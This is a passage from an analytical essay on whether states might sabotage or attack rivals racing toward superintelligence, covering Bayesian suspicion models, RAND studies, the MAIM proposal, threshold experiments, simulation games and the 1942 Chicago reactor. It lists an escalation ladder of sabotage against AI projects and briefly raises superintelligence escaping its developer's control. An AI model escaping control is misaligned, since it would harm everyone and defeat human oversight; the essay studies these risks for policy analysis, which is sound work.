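Suppose that B would lose 100 if A crossed the threshold, and that an attack would halve the risk but lose B 10. Attacking is worthwhile if B puts the chance of an imminent crossing above 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, four out of five attacks would hit a rival that was not about to cross. A more effective attack is worthwhile on weaker evidence. If it removed all of the risk, B would gain from attacking at any chance above 10 per cent, and up to nine in ten attacks would be mistaken.

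B's suspicion depends on how reliable the signs are. Suppose B initially puts the chance of an imminent crossing at 10 per cent, then sees a warning sign, such as a sudden jump in the price A pays for experiments or a halt to A's public releases. The sign appears in 80 per cent of cases where a crossing is imminent. Bayes' rule gives the following updated probabilities for different false-alarm rates.

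| How often the sign appears when no crossing is imminent | Chance of a crossing once B sees the sign | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | Yes |
| 20% | 31% | Yes |
| 40% | 18% | No |

In the middle row, B attacks even though its rival is probably innocent. If the sign were less reliable, B would hold back because the evidence would be too weak, and if it were more reliable, a smaller share of B's attacks would be mistaken. So a moderately reliable sign can be more dangerous to an innocent rival than a very unreliable one.

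A rival that really is about to cross the threshold has reason to hide it, and hiding works as long as B was not very suspicious to begin with. Suppose A hides well enough that the sign appears in only 20 per cent of real crossings, down from 80, while the false alarm rate stays at 20 per cent. B then learns nothing from the sign, so it still puts the chance that A is about to cross at 10 per cent and does not attack.

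But hiding can backfire when suspicion is already high. Suppose B initially sees a 25 per cent chance that A is crossing the threshold, and the sign appears 20 per cent of the time when A is not. If the sign appears in 80 per cent of real crossings, not seeing it lowers B's estimate to 8 per cent, and B holds back. If A's secrecy means that the sign appears in only 30 per cent of real crossings, not seeing it lowers the estimate only to 23 per cent, and B attacks whether or not it sees the sign. If A is nowhere near the threshold, secrecy therefore raises its chance of being attacked from 20 per cent to 100 per cent, and it would gain by opening its laboratories. A statement like Anthropic's declaration in November could raise a foreign government's initial suspicion without giving it a way to tell how close the company was.

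B also has to choose when to attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2016), models a state building a bomb while another state has imperfect information about its progress. The second state has reason to wait while it thinks the bomb is far from finished, because the programme may stall. Once it thinks success is close, it has reason to bargain or attack. It acts too late if it underestimates the programme's progress, and may fight over a bomb that is years away if it overestimates it.

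Waiting can also be valuable in the AI example. If B puts the chance at 25 per cent, attacking now gains it 2.5 on average (a quarter of 50, minus the 10 it loses by attacking). If it could instead find out the truth in three months and attack only if a crossing was near, an equally effective attack would gain it 10 on average. Waiting remains better as long as the later attack would still remove more than a fifth of the risk. If the leader could disperse its systems or make them much more powerful in those three months, B might have to act before it knew whether a crossing was near. Rapid progress therefore encourages an attack by leaving less time to check the evidence, in addition to the problem it creates for bargaining.

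### Four variables from RAND

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines what might push a state towards such an attack. It considers AGI, defined as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the framework's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025).

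*The expected shift in the balance of power.* Leaders face the most pressure to attack when they expect a large, fast and lasting shift. They are most likely to do so if they believe AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also think that whoever gets it first will stay ahead. If AI instead spreads slowly through an economy and its armed forces, a laggard has time to catch up. The expected shift largely determines the loss in the break-even calculation.

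*The effectiveness of preventive strategies.* An attack has to delay the rival long enough to matter. If AGI depends on a few enormous data centres, disabling them can do a lot of damage. Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersing data centres, hardening them against attack and building spares. If these measures mean that an attack removes a quarter of the risk instead of half, the break-even chance rises from 20 to 40 per cent.

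The greatest danger of a preventive attack is that the victim may retaliate and start a general war. Suppose that an attack has a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, which B considers ten times as bad as a rival crossing the threshold. This adds 50 to the attack's expected harm to B, raising it from 10 to 60. The attack would never be worthwhile, because it would avert an expected loss of only 50 even if a crossing were certain. But if B considers a rival's superintelligence as bad as nuclear war, the loss from a crossing is 1,000 instead of 100, and the attack is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds 12 per cent. A leader's beliefs about the technology can therefore outweigh the fear of nuclear war, which has prevented direct war between the great powers for eighty years.

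*The perceived inevitability of conflict.* A stronger rival is dangerous only if it will use its strength, whether by attacking or by making excessive demands. If B thinks there is only an even chance that A would do so, B's expected loss halves and the break-even chance again rises to 40 per cent. Reassurance can therefore help even if the race doesn't change.

Burdette and Demelash applied the framework to three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A leader would have to believe that the shift would be decisive, that force could prevent it, and that the fighting would not grow into a general war as bad as the shift itself. Few situations meet all these conditions. They did not quantify this probability, and even a small probability of war between nuclear powers is serious.

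They also found that states are relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is surprising because discussion of the race usually concentrates on a desperate laggard. But a state that already has AGI may be able to attack more effectively and at less risk, and it no longer has to guess whether the technology works. The laggard has more to lose, but it has worse weapons and information. A laggard that understands this has another reason to hurry, since its rival may attack it after crossing the threshold.

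Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers. Leaders need to know how powerful AI might become, but those who believe the warning are more likely to attack. According to the abstract of RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a paper on how states might respond if a rival seemed about to win the race, uncertainty can lead them to attack because they fear the worst, or to hold back because they do not want to take a great risk over a danger whose size and date are unclear. An adviser who makes the danger vivid without making its date any clearer is probably encouraging leaders to attack.

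Essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) consider whether such fears would be justified. Fearon argues that AGI will not free states from the threat of nuclear retaliation, because a rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect their controls from other networks, or find another way to deliver them. This limits what a laggard can lose, which weakens the commitment problem that Fearon described thirty years earlier. But Karl Mueller in effect replies that a state could still attack because it fears being disarmed, even if no AI system could disarm it.

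### How mutual sabotage would work

Burdette and Demelash treat a preventive attack as a danger to reduce, but a well-known proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) would use the threat of one to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before moving to Meta. They call the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed in return.

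Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state raced for superintelligence and lost control of the system, everyone's survival would be at risk, while if it kept control, it could threaten the survival of other states. Other states would accept neither outcome, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A state that expected this would have little reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the great powers are already in this situation and that governments should work to make it more stable.

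They give an example of an escalation ladder.

| Step | What a state might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spy on developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal a trained model, secretly spoil training runs, or make chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Delete code, or launch cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants |
| Physical attack | Destroy data centres or power plants |
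| Broader hostilities | Attack many data centres at once, or threaten things that have nothing to do with AI |

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, but data centres above ground currently have no defence against hypersonic missiles. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies, hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it.

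The lower steps make sabotage more likely than one would expect from the figures for a full attack. If a covert operation means a loss of only 1 and removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth doing once the chance of a crossing exceeds 10 per cent. If a missile strike means a loss of 40 and removes four-fifths of the risk, it is worth doing above 50 per cent and better than the covert operation above about 56 per cent. A cautious state might therefore begin small-scale sabotage while it still thought a crossing was unlikely.

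Hendrycks and colleagues variously describe the trigger for an attack as an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" and as "destabilizing" projects. They write that a state should expect to lose its project if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk, so the trigger is the belief of whichever rival is most alarmed. Their clearest example of a dangerous project is an *intelligence recursion*, their name for fully automated AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person.

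A rival that waits for full automation of research before attacking could act too late. If returns to research, r, are 2, progress may start to accelerate when AI supplies only half of the research labour. If r is below 1, the rival might attack a laboratory whose progress was already slowing down.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states would have to work to maintain MAIM. They say states should make their steps of escalation clear, so that nobody mistakes an act of sabotage for the start of a war. In their view, states should also build data centres far from cities and agree not to bury or fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 to keep each other vulnerable. Inspections would help distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. In time, AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether a project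 complied, without revealing its secrets. The standoff is meant to be temporary and to give states time to make such arrangements.

Part of this advice works against the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but they also recommend covert cyberattacks because training runs are so unpredictable that the victim may not notice. A developer that mistakes sabotage for a bug will fix the bug and continue, having lost time but received no warning. If an enemy secretly halves the improvement from each training run, a company estimating its returns to research may also conclude that AI progress is nearing a natural limit, and it may tell its government that no threshold is near.

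### No obvious moment to attack

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early critique of MAIM by RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), examines what the proposal would mean for the United States and China. Mazarr summarises their objections and offers an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

They doubt that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that spies could learn enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could prevent the attack. Each government would watch the other obsessively for signs of that moment, and could easily imagine signs that weren't there. They call the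 likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. MAD kept the peace because each side could strike back after an attack, so neither gained by going first. MAIM requires each side to stay ready to go first, which would turn a moment of confusion into a reason to attack. A state that was sure it could retaliate could wait for better evidence.

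The problem is worse if a leader approaches the threshold gradually. Delaney calls this salami-slicing. The leader adds a little computing power or makes its training runs slightly longer, and no single step seems to justify a war. The laggard may still gain by attacking once enough steps have accumulated. Suppose each step raises its expected loss by 2, and an attack would halve the accumulated loss but itself inflict a loss of 10 on the laggard. Attacking becomes worthwhile after the tenth step, even though that step was no more alarming than the ninth. But the two sides will probably count the steps differently, so the leader may be attacked when it believes it has several steps left.

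Sarah Kreps, in her contribution to Kreps and colleagues, considers this ambiguous period more dangerous than AGI itself, because states misjudge each other when they cannot tell what a rival can do or how it will react. She therefore thinks a fast and fairly open race might be safer than a slow and secret one, provided that governments can track each other's test results and computing power. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger, since competitors already neglect safety and security when they hurry. Kreps makes a good case for openness, but the commitment problem weakens her case for speed, because knowing how fast a rival is pulling ahead does not help a state that cannot be compensated for falling behind.

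Inspections could replace some of the guesswork, but inspectors would have to know what to look for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military uses of AI often function identically, so a state could not prove its AI was civilian without exposing economic and military secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would mark military systems as distinct, for example by using different hardware. This would help inspectors tell a weapons project from a chatbot. It would help less with an automated research laboratory, which might be purely commercial until its government took it over.

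### Can deterrence work without a clear line?

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). According to Delaney, they conceded that the comparison with nuclear deterrence was loose, but held that the argument for MAIM does not depend on it. This answers some objections, including part of Mazarr's historical one, but MAIM still requires knowing when to act, with or without the nuclear comparison.

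Delaney, drawing on that reply and several critiques, gives two answers to the objection that there is no line. First, states can be deterred without knowing exactly where the line is. Nobody has specified what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that no NATO country would ever shoot. Second, the attacks can reveal the line. China would begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show the United States what China would not accept while there was still time to negotiate.

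These are good answers when both governments know roughly what behaviour is provocative, as a pilot near a border knows that crossing it is dangerous. A leader that does not believe in the threshold has no such warning. Minor sabotage could provide one, but only if the leader could tell who attacked and why, which covert methods are meant to conceal. Gradual escalation may also be too slow: if progress is doubling every month, a laggard that takes six months to build up to its strongest measures may use them too late.

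David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a line at automated AI research would be hard to observe and would leave too little time to act. He proposed that states choose an earlier line they can monitor, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Inspectors could then count chips instead of judging how much research AI had taken over.

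An earlier line is easier to see but harder to enforce by attack. If crossing it means only a 5 per cent chance that superintelligence is near, an attack with a loss of 10 would leave the laggard worse off on average, even if it removed all of the risk. The laggard would have to rely on measures with smaller losses, such as covert sabotage or trade restrictions, or both sides would have to accept the line in an agreement. MIRI's refinement therefore makes MAIM more like a treaty with sabotage as a last resort than a self-sustaining balance.

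### The gap between rivals

Delaney questions whether anyone should be looking for a threshold. Reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically let the United States dominate it, because the outcome depends on the gap in ability between the two countries' AI. If China always had AI almost as good as America's, it would probably keep its power however capable both countries' AI became.

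A worried laggard should therefore watch how far ahead the leader is and whether the gap is growing. It already knows its own capabilities, so it only needs to learn the leader's. It can also reduce the danger by catching up instead of attacking. It could do this by stealing the leader's model, though it would need enough chips to run it. A leader that wants to avoid an attack can slow down or share some of its progress, and neither requires agreement on what superintelligence is. In the four-year example, keeping the gap small has the same effect as making the shift gradual.

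The gap matters much less for the other danger in MAIM, loss of control. If an American system escaped and harmed everyone, China would suffer even if its own systems were only a week behind. This risk depends on the system's absolute level of ability and how well its developer can control it. A laggard therefore needs to watch for both dangers, and reducing one can increase the other. Helping the laggard catch up makes domination less likely, but it brings a second risky project close to the same level.

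Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work by dividing it into three premises. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China is considering sabotage. He gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% | Automated research could turn a small lead into a decisive one | Nuclear deterrence may survive, and many influential Chinese figures doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence |
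| China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | Governments will take great risks to keep their sovereignty | China fears retaliation and may think it can catch up |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | The public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China | Officials may think China is bluffing, or refuse to look weak |

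Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. Delaney's figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China sabotages American projects and the United States does not back down. The two probabilities are fairly close, so even if MAIM is likely to be tried, it may not end in restraint. These numbers are one analyst's judgement and depend on his definition of success, because a six-month delay would matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion and very little over decades of gradual progress.

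His estimates interact. If China expects the United States to escalate, it is less likely to act. If the United States expects that China will act and that it will itself have to give way, it may decide not to race, or at least not to race visibly. Delaney also notes that, near the top of the ladder, a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas could look like the start of a nuclear war until it landed, because China apparently has no missile able to reach the United States that Americans would know was not nuclear.

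### Safer targets or easier ones

Critics of MAIM mostly want to make AI projects hard to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from many small advances and to arrive unevenly, with large gains in some fields long before others. On that view, a rival may never face sudden defeat, and the greater dangers are terrorists, accidents and other harms that bombing a data centre would not prevent. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence about each other, keep up with each other's progress, and make their societies harder to disrupt. They would also disperse and conceal their data centres and defend them well. He admits that everything could change if a single, profound threshold appeared.

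In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise look to resilience to deter conflict over AI while allowing American progress to continue. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack: make it unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or give the rival a reason to prefer peace, such as access to the technology. Resilience works whoever the attacker is, but Mueller warns that retaliation is a weak threat against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish.

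Hendrycks and colleagues want the opposite, since MAIM is meant to prevent a project that nobody can stop. Delaney argues that people who prefer MAIM to an unchecked American race should keep data centres remote and vulnerable and should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, because a state that can spy and hack has less need to use missiles, while people who prefer the American race should do the reverse. The disagreement is partly about whether a war over AI would be worse than a superintelligence that its owner cannot control, which no study of deterrence can settle.

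Resilience also creates a commitment problem. Suppose A announces that all its AI research will move into bunkers within three years. An attack today would remove half of B's risk and would be worthwhile at a 20 per cent chance of a crossing. Once the bunkers are finished, an attack would remove only a tenth of the risk and would not be worthwhile even if a crossing were certain. B sees its last chance to act approaching, and that deadline is much easier to observe than any threshold in AI. A could lower the danger by letting B inspect the work inside, or by hardening its data centres no faster than B hardens its own.

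## Laboratory experiments and simulation games

Game theorists usually assume that players work out their best move and expect their rivals to do the same. Experimenters can check this by paying people to play the games. Some of the most relevant experiments come from research on climate change, where countries also face a dangerous threshold whose position nobody knows.

### A known threshold and an uncertain one

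Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game in groups of ten without telling them it was about the climate. Each student had €11 and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool earned each group member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

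Ten groups played each of four versions. In the basic version the threshold was 150 chips. In the other three, the students contributed before a spinning wheel set the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), or both.

| What students knew exactly | Groups that avoided disaster | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 8 of 10 | 151 chips |
| Threshold only | 10 of 10 | 156 chips |
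| Loss only | 0 of 10 | 77 chips |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 80 chips |

Groups did no worse when they were unsure how bad the disaster would be, but they did much worse when they were unsure where the threshold lay. Only four of the 20 groups facing an uncertain threshold gave themselves any chance of avoiding disaster, and none of those chances was above 20 per cent.

The incentives explain most of this. Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150, and nine students contribute 15 chips each. Contributing 15 chips would cost the tenth student €6. If she keeps the money, she loses €15 in the disaster and the €0.75 that her chips would have earned her. She does better by contributing, so 15 chips each is a Nash equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because no student can reach the threshold alone. The group only has to coordinate on the better of the two, as in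 a trust dilemma.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each €1 chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the student who buys it, and the chip also earns her €0.05, so she pays €1 for a benefit of €0.20. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten students together. The uncertainty therefore turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the group would gain if everyone bought more but each student does better by leaving it to the others. In earlier theoretical work, Barrett wrote that with a known threshold "nature herself enforces an agreement". With an uncertain one, a small amount of cheating will probably go unpunished.

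### How much uncertainty is too much

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, went on to look for the point where cooperation breaks down. They kept the average threshold at 150 and varied the range around it. A €1 chip is worth buying if

loss / width of the range + €0.05 ≥ €1.

With a loss of €15, cooperation is an equilibrium if the range is no wider than 15.8 chips. Ten groups played in each of the following conditions.

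| Possible threshold | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 games, the other six groups still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. In the 140–160 games, nobody escaped. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 therefore saved no one, while narrowing it from 20 to 10 made a large difference. If AI works similarly, scientists could make great progress in locating a threshold without changing how anyone behaves. (The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012 exactly, so they are apparently the same games and not a second confirmation.)

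The critical width depends on the size of the loss. If the disaster took €150 from each student, cooperation would be an equilibrium for ranges up to 158 chips wide, and the 100–200 game would become a coordination game. A government that considers loss of control catastrophic enough might therefore support restraint even if it is very unsure where the danger begins. Laboratories cannot afford to test this with losses large enough to frighten participants.

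*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. Studies disagree on whether it also helps to know how likely each possible threshold is. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some find that groups do better with this knowledge, and others find no significant effect. AI developers have not agreed on how likely each possible superintelligence threshold is.

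Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that early warning signals will prevent cooperation from failing. The signals may be false or never appear, they may not narrow the range of possible thresholds enough, and they tend to arrive when few options remain. They recommend a punishment that does not depend on the threshold, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Such restrictions work if a country loses more by staying outside the treaty than it gains by free-riding.

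### What carries over to an AI race

If losing control of a superintelligence would harm everyone, a laboratory that slows down gives up time and revenue while its rivals share the benefit. Each further advance is also unlikely to be the one that crosses the threshold. The Magdeburg games have both features, and pledges that nobody enforces are weak in them too.

None of the students wanted to cross the threshold, but in an AI race one side may expect to gain from crossing it. If crossing had paid one student €20 instead of taking €15 from her, she would have contributed nothing wherever the threshold was, and learning its exact position would only have shown her how close she was. The finding that a known threshold makes people cooperate therefore depends on everyone believing that crossing it would be bad.

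The students could also make up for one another. If one gave nothing, the other nine could still reach 150 by giving 17 chips each, and each would lose less that way than in the disaster. A laboratory cannot make up for a rival's crossing the threshold by pausing its own work, so an agreement on AI needs every developer capable of crossing to keep it. That is a harder condition to meet than a group total.

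An AI race has few players, which makes cooperation easier. In both groups that failed with a known threshold and a known loss, a single student gave far less than he or she had pledged. If one player in 100 does this, about 10 per cent of groups of ten will include such a player, but only 2 per cent of pairs. Inequality between the players probably makes cooperation harder. The students had an obvious fair share of 15 chips each, and about half chose exactly that when they knew the threshold. A leader and a laggard have no such obvious split, because a pause will look unfair to the laggard if it preserves the leader's advantage and to the leader if it doesn't.

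### Three kinds of doubt

In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, uncertainty about who will win makes a pause more attractive. This need not contradict the experiments, because the students were uncertain about where the threshold was. A government may also doubt that there is any threshold at all.

| Doubt | Effect on incentives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the line? | One more step will probably be safe, so each side is tempted to take it | Experiments with students |
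| Does it exist? | The expected danger and the expected prize both shrink | Calculation only |
| Who will reach it first? | A little extra speed is less likely to decide the race, so caution loses less | Race models |

Cooperation can survive doubt about whether the threshold exists. Suppose the students knew that the threshold, if there was one, was at 150 chips. When the other nine give 15 chips each, a student who gives nothing saves €5.25, after subtracting what her contributed chips would have earned her. Contributing is still better if the chance that the threshold exists is above 35 per cent, because her expected loss from giving nothing is then larger than the saving. The games with an uncertain loss offer some indirect support, since students seemed to respond to the average loss, but the loss in those games was always at least €10, so they did not test the possibility of no loss.

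A single discovery can reduce all three doubts at once and have opposite effects on the race. Suppose A and B both learn that a particular training method will produce superintelligence within a year. They now know that the threshold exists and roughly where it is, which helps them coordinate if both fear crossing it. They also know what to hurry towards, so speed is more likely to decide the winner. Whether they agree to a treaty or race faster depends on whether they think mainly about the danger or the prize.

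An agreed limit on training runs, like the one Abecassis proposed, would remove the doubt about where the threshold lies. A breach would carry no automatic penalty, however, so the other parties would have to punish any state that crossed it.

### An AI race played for money

Unlike the climate games, the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has a winner. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

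Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. Players also earned points in each round: 1 each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 for the Unsafe player and 0.6 for the Safe one. The winner then faced the risk of a setback that wiped out all these earnings. That risk was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a fixed maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

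Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would play more safely with a maximum of 90 per cent than with one of 60, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time with either maximum. With a maximum of 10 per cent, which the researchers added later, they chose it 64 per cent of the time.

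The payoffs help to explain why the difference between a maximum risk of 60 and 90 per cent mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. If the player chooses Unsafe once, the half-step gained is enough to win the whole prize, and the player faces only a ninth of the maximum risk. The expected payoff is then about 103 points with a maximum of 60 per cent and 99 with a maximum of 90. Choosing Unsafe every time would earn far less than 59 in both cases. So even a severe penalty for choosing Unsafe throughout a race does little to deter a player from choosing it once near the end of a close one.

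Players responded to their rivals. In one statistical model, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. Some of this may only reflect that certain pairs were riskier throughout. For players who had just chosen Safe, the multiplier was 1.9 in a model that did not adjust for such differences and 1.3 in one that did, and the smaller figure narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual level. Matching an Unsafe rival was also a sensible way to avoid losing the prize, so the result does not show whether players acted out of fear or calculation.

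The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed model, players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had chosen Safe. But by the same estimates, leaders who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again. The analyses of race position and rivals' moves were also exploratory, because the researchers chose them after seeing that their original predictions had failed. Earlier contest experiments give the idea some support. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several in which people took more risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the reward.

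The experiment left out the danger people fear most in an AI race, that one competitor's carelessness could harm the others. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the winner. The race also had no threshold and ended at an unpredictable moment. The players could not negotiate, whereas the students in Magdeburg could at least exchange pledges.

### Simulation games

In a simulation game, officials and experts act out a crisis over a few hours, usually with a facilitator who introduces events and decides what happens next. This allows for bargaining, bluffing and confusion that a simple experiment excludes. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes hundreds of such exercises. Girven counted 52 two-hour sessions over about a year, using nine scenarios. Participants played for a combined total of more than 1,400 hours, which works out to about 13 people per session, and came from government, research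 and industry.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains the game's format in a report on a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players face an acute crisis for American security that is also a "signpost" on the way to transformative AI, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. The designers write this threshold into the scenario and players decide what to do about it, so the game does not test whether a real government would recognise it.

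The rival's behaviour may also be scripted. For a scenario called Robot Insurgency, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) assembled a mock committee of the US National Security Council to recommend an American response. If all the players advise the same government, the game can show how Americans might argue about a foreign power, but not how that power would react to them.

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, gives players more control over the competition. They act for governments and AI companies whose interests often conflict. Facilitators have repeatedly seen players respond to a destabilising race by negotiating international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity often proved critical, and unexpected crises could dramatically change a game. The pattern of agreement followed by strain fits a trust dilemma, but it would also appear if the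 facilitators had built the game around the importance of cooperation, or if the people who volunteer for such games already believed in it.

In some exercises, participants discuss scenarios without making moves. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, and Canada's Privy Council Office brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five futures they discussed, which ranged from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls. The organisers defined these futures by how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are near the front. Two of the futures differed mainly in the number of developers near the front. One had several controllable superintelligences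 and a risk of war between their owners, and the other had only one and a risk of global tyranny.

Participants suggested that scientists should define the abilities above which building a system would need permission, and that states should consider protocols for predictable sabotage and retaliation. These are considered opinions, but they do not show what anyone would do if a rival were a month from the threshold. The organisers had sent participants a background paper on the scenarios, so the discussion began from the organisers' view of which futures mattered.

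Games like these are weak evidence about how real leaders would behave. Players who start a war don't have to live with the result or answer to a party, an army and an electorate, as a president does. Two hours is also too short to reproduce the ambiguous evidence that would accumulate slowly before a real threshold. Facilitators can steer a game without meaning to, since they decide whether a sabotage attempt succeeds or an inspection finds anything.

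There are also often few comparable sessions. Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency four times. If each committee had chosen between two options by tossing a coin, all four would have made the same choice one time in eight. To learn how players react to an approaching rival, designers would have to run many sessions that differed only in how close the rival appeared to be, and have people play both sides. They would also learn more about how players recognise a threshold if some sessions contained none and the players did not know which.

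## Historical cases of technical thresholds and the races toward them

The designers of a simulation game decide where the threshold is, but scientists and governments in the early nuclear age had to find out where it was, often while believing that a rival was doing the same. The archives now show much of what they thought at the time. The five cases below all come from the United States between 1942 and 1964.

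### The Chicago reactor, 1942

When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split and release two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Many neutrons escape or are absorbed by impurities before they can split a nucleus. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

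Fermi, who in 1939 had been nearly sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, led the attempt to produce one at the University of Chicago. His team planned a "pile" of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium inside. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, most physicists who knew the problem in early 1942 thought a pile would probably work if the materials were pure enough. The quickest way to find out was to build one, but for nearly nine months the team did not have enough material and could only take careful measurements on small piles.

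These measurements gave the value of k for an infinitely large pile of the same design, which would lose no neutrons through its surface. With the commercial uranium oxide of late 1941, k was about 0.87. Purer oxide raised it to 0.98 in the spring of 1942 and 1.007 in July. From then on, the physicists had good evidence that a large enough pile would cross the threshold, though they still had to find out how large it needed to be.

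They built the full pile one layer at a time and measured it as it grew. A few uranium nuclei split without being hit, so the pile always contained some stray neutrons. If these add S neutrons in each generation, the total is

S + S × k + S × k² + … = S / (1 − k),

where k is now the value for the pile as it stands, including losses through its surface. The total is 10 times S when k is 0.9 and 100 times S when k is 0.99. Most of the rise comes at the very end, so the count itself is hard to extrapolate. Its inverse is much easier, because it falls to zero as k reaches 1. Fermi plotted a version of the inverse, R²/A, where A is the neutron activity at the centre and R is the pile's effective radius.

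The readings fall from 390 at layer 15 to 9.5 at layer 54. They appear in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), a wartime report the government released ten years later. Anyone can repeat the forecast by drawing a straight line through two readings and seeing where it reaches zero.

| Line through the readings at | Forecast of the threshold |
|---|---|
| Layers 15 and 25 | Layer 47 or 48 |
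| Layers 25 and 36 | Layer 49 or 50 |
| Layers 36 and 45 | Layer 53 |
| Layers 45 and 51 | Layer 54 |
| Layers 51 and 54 | Layer 56 |

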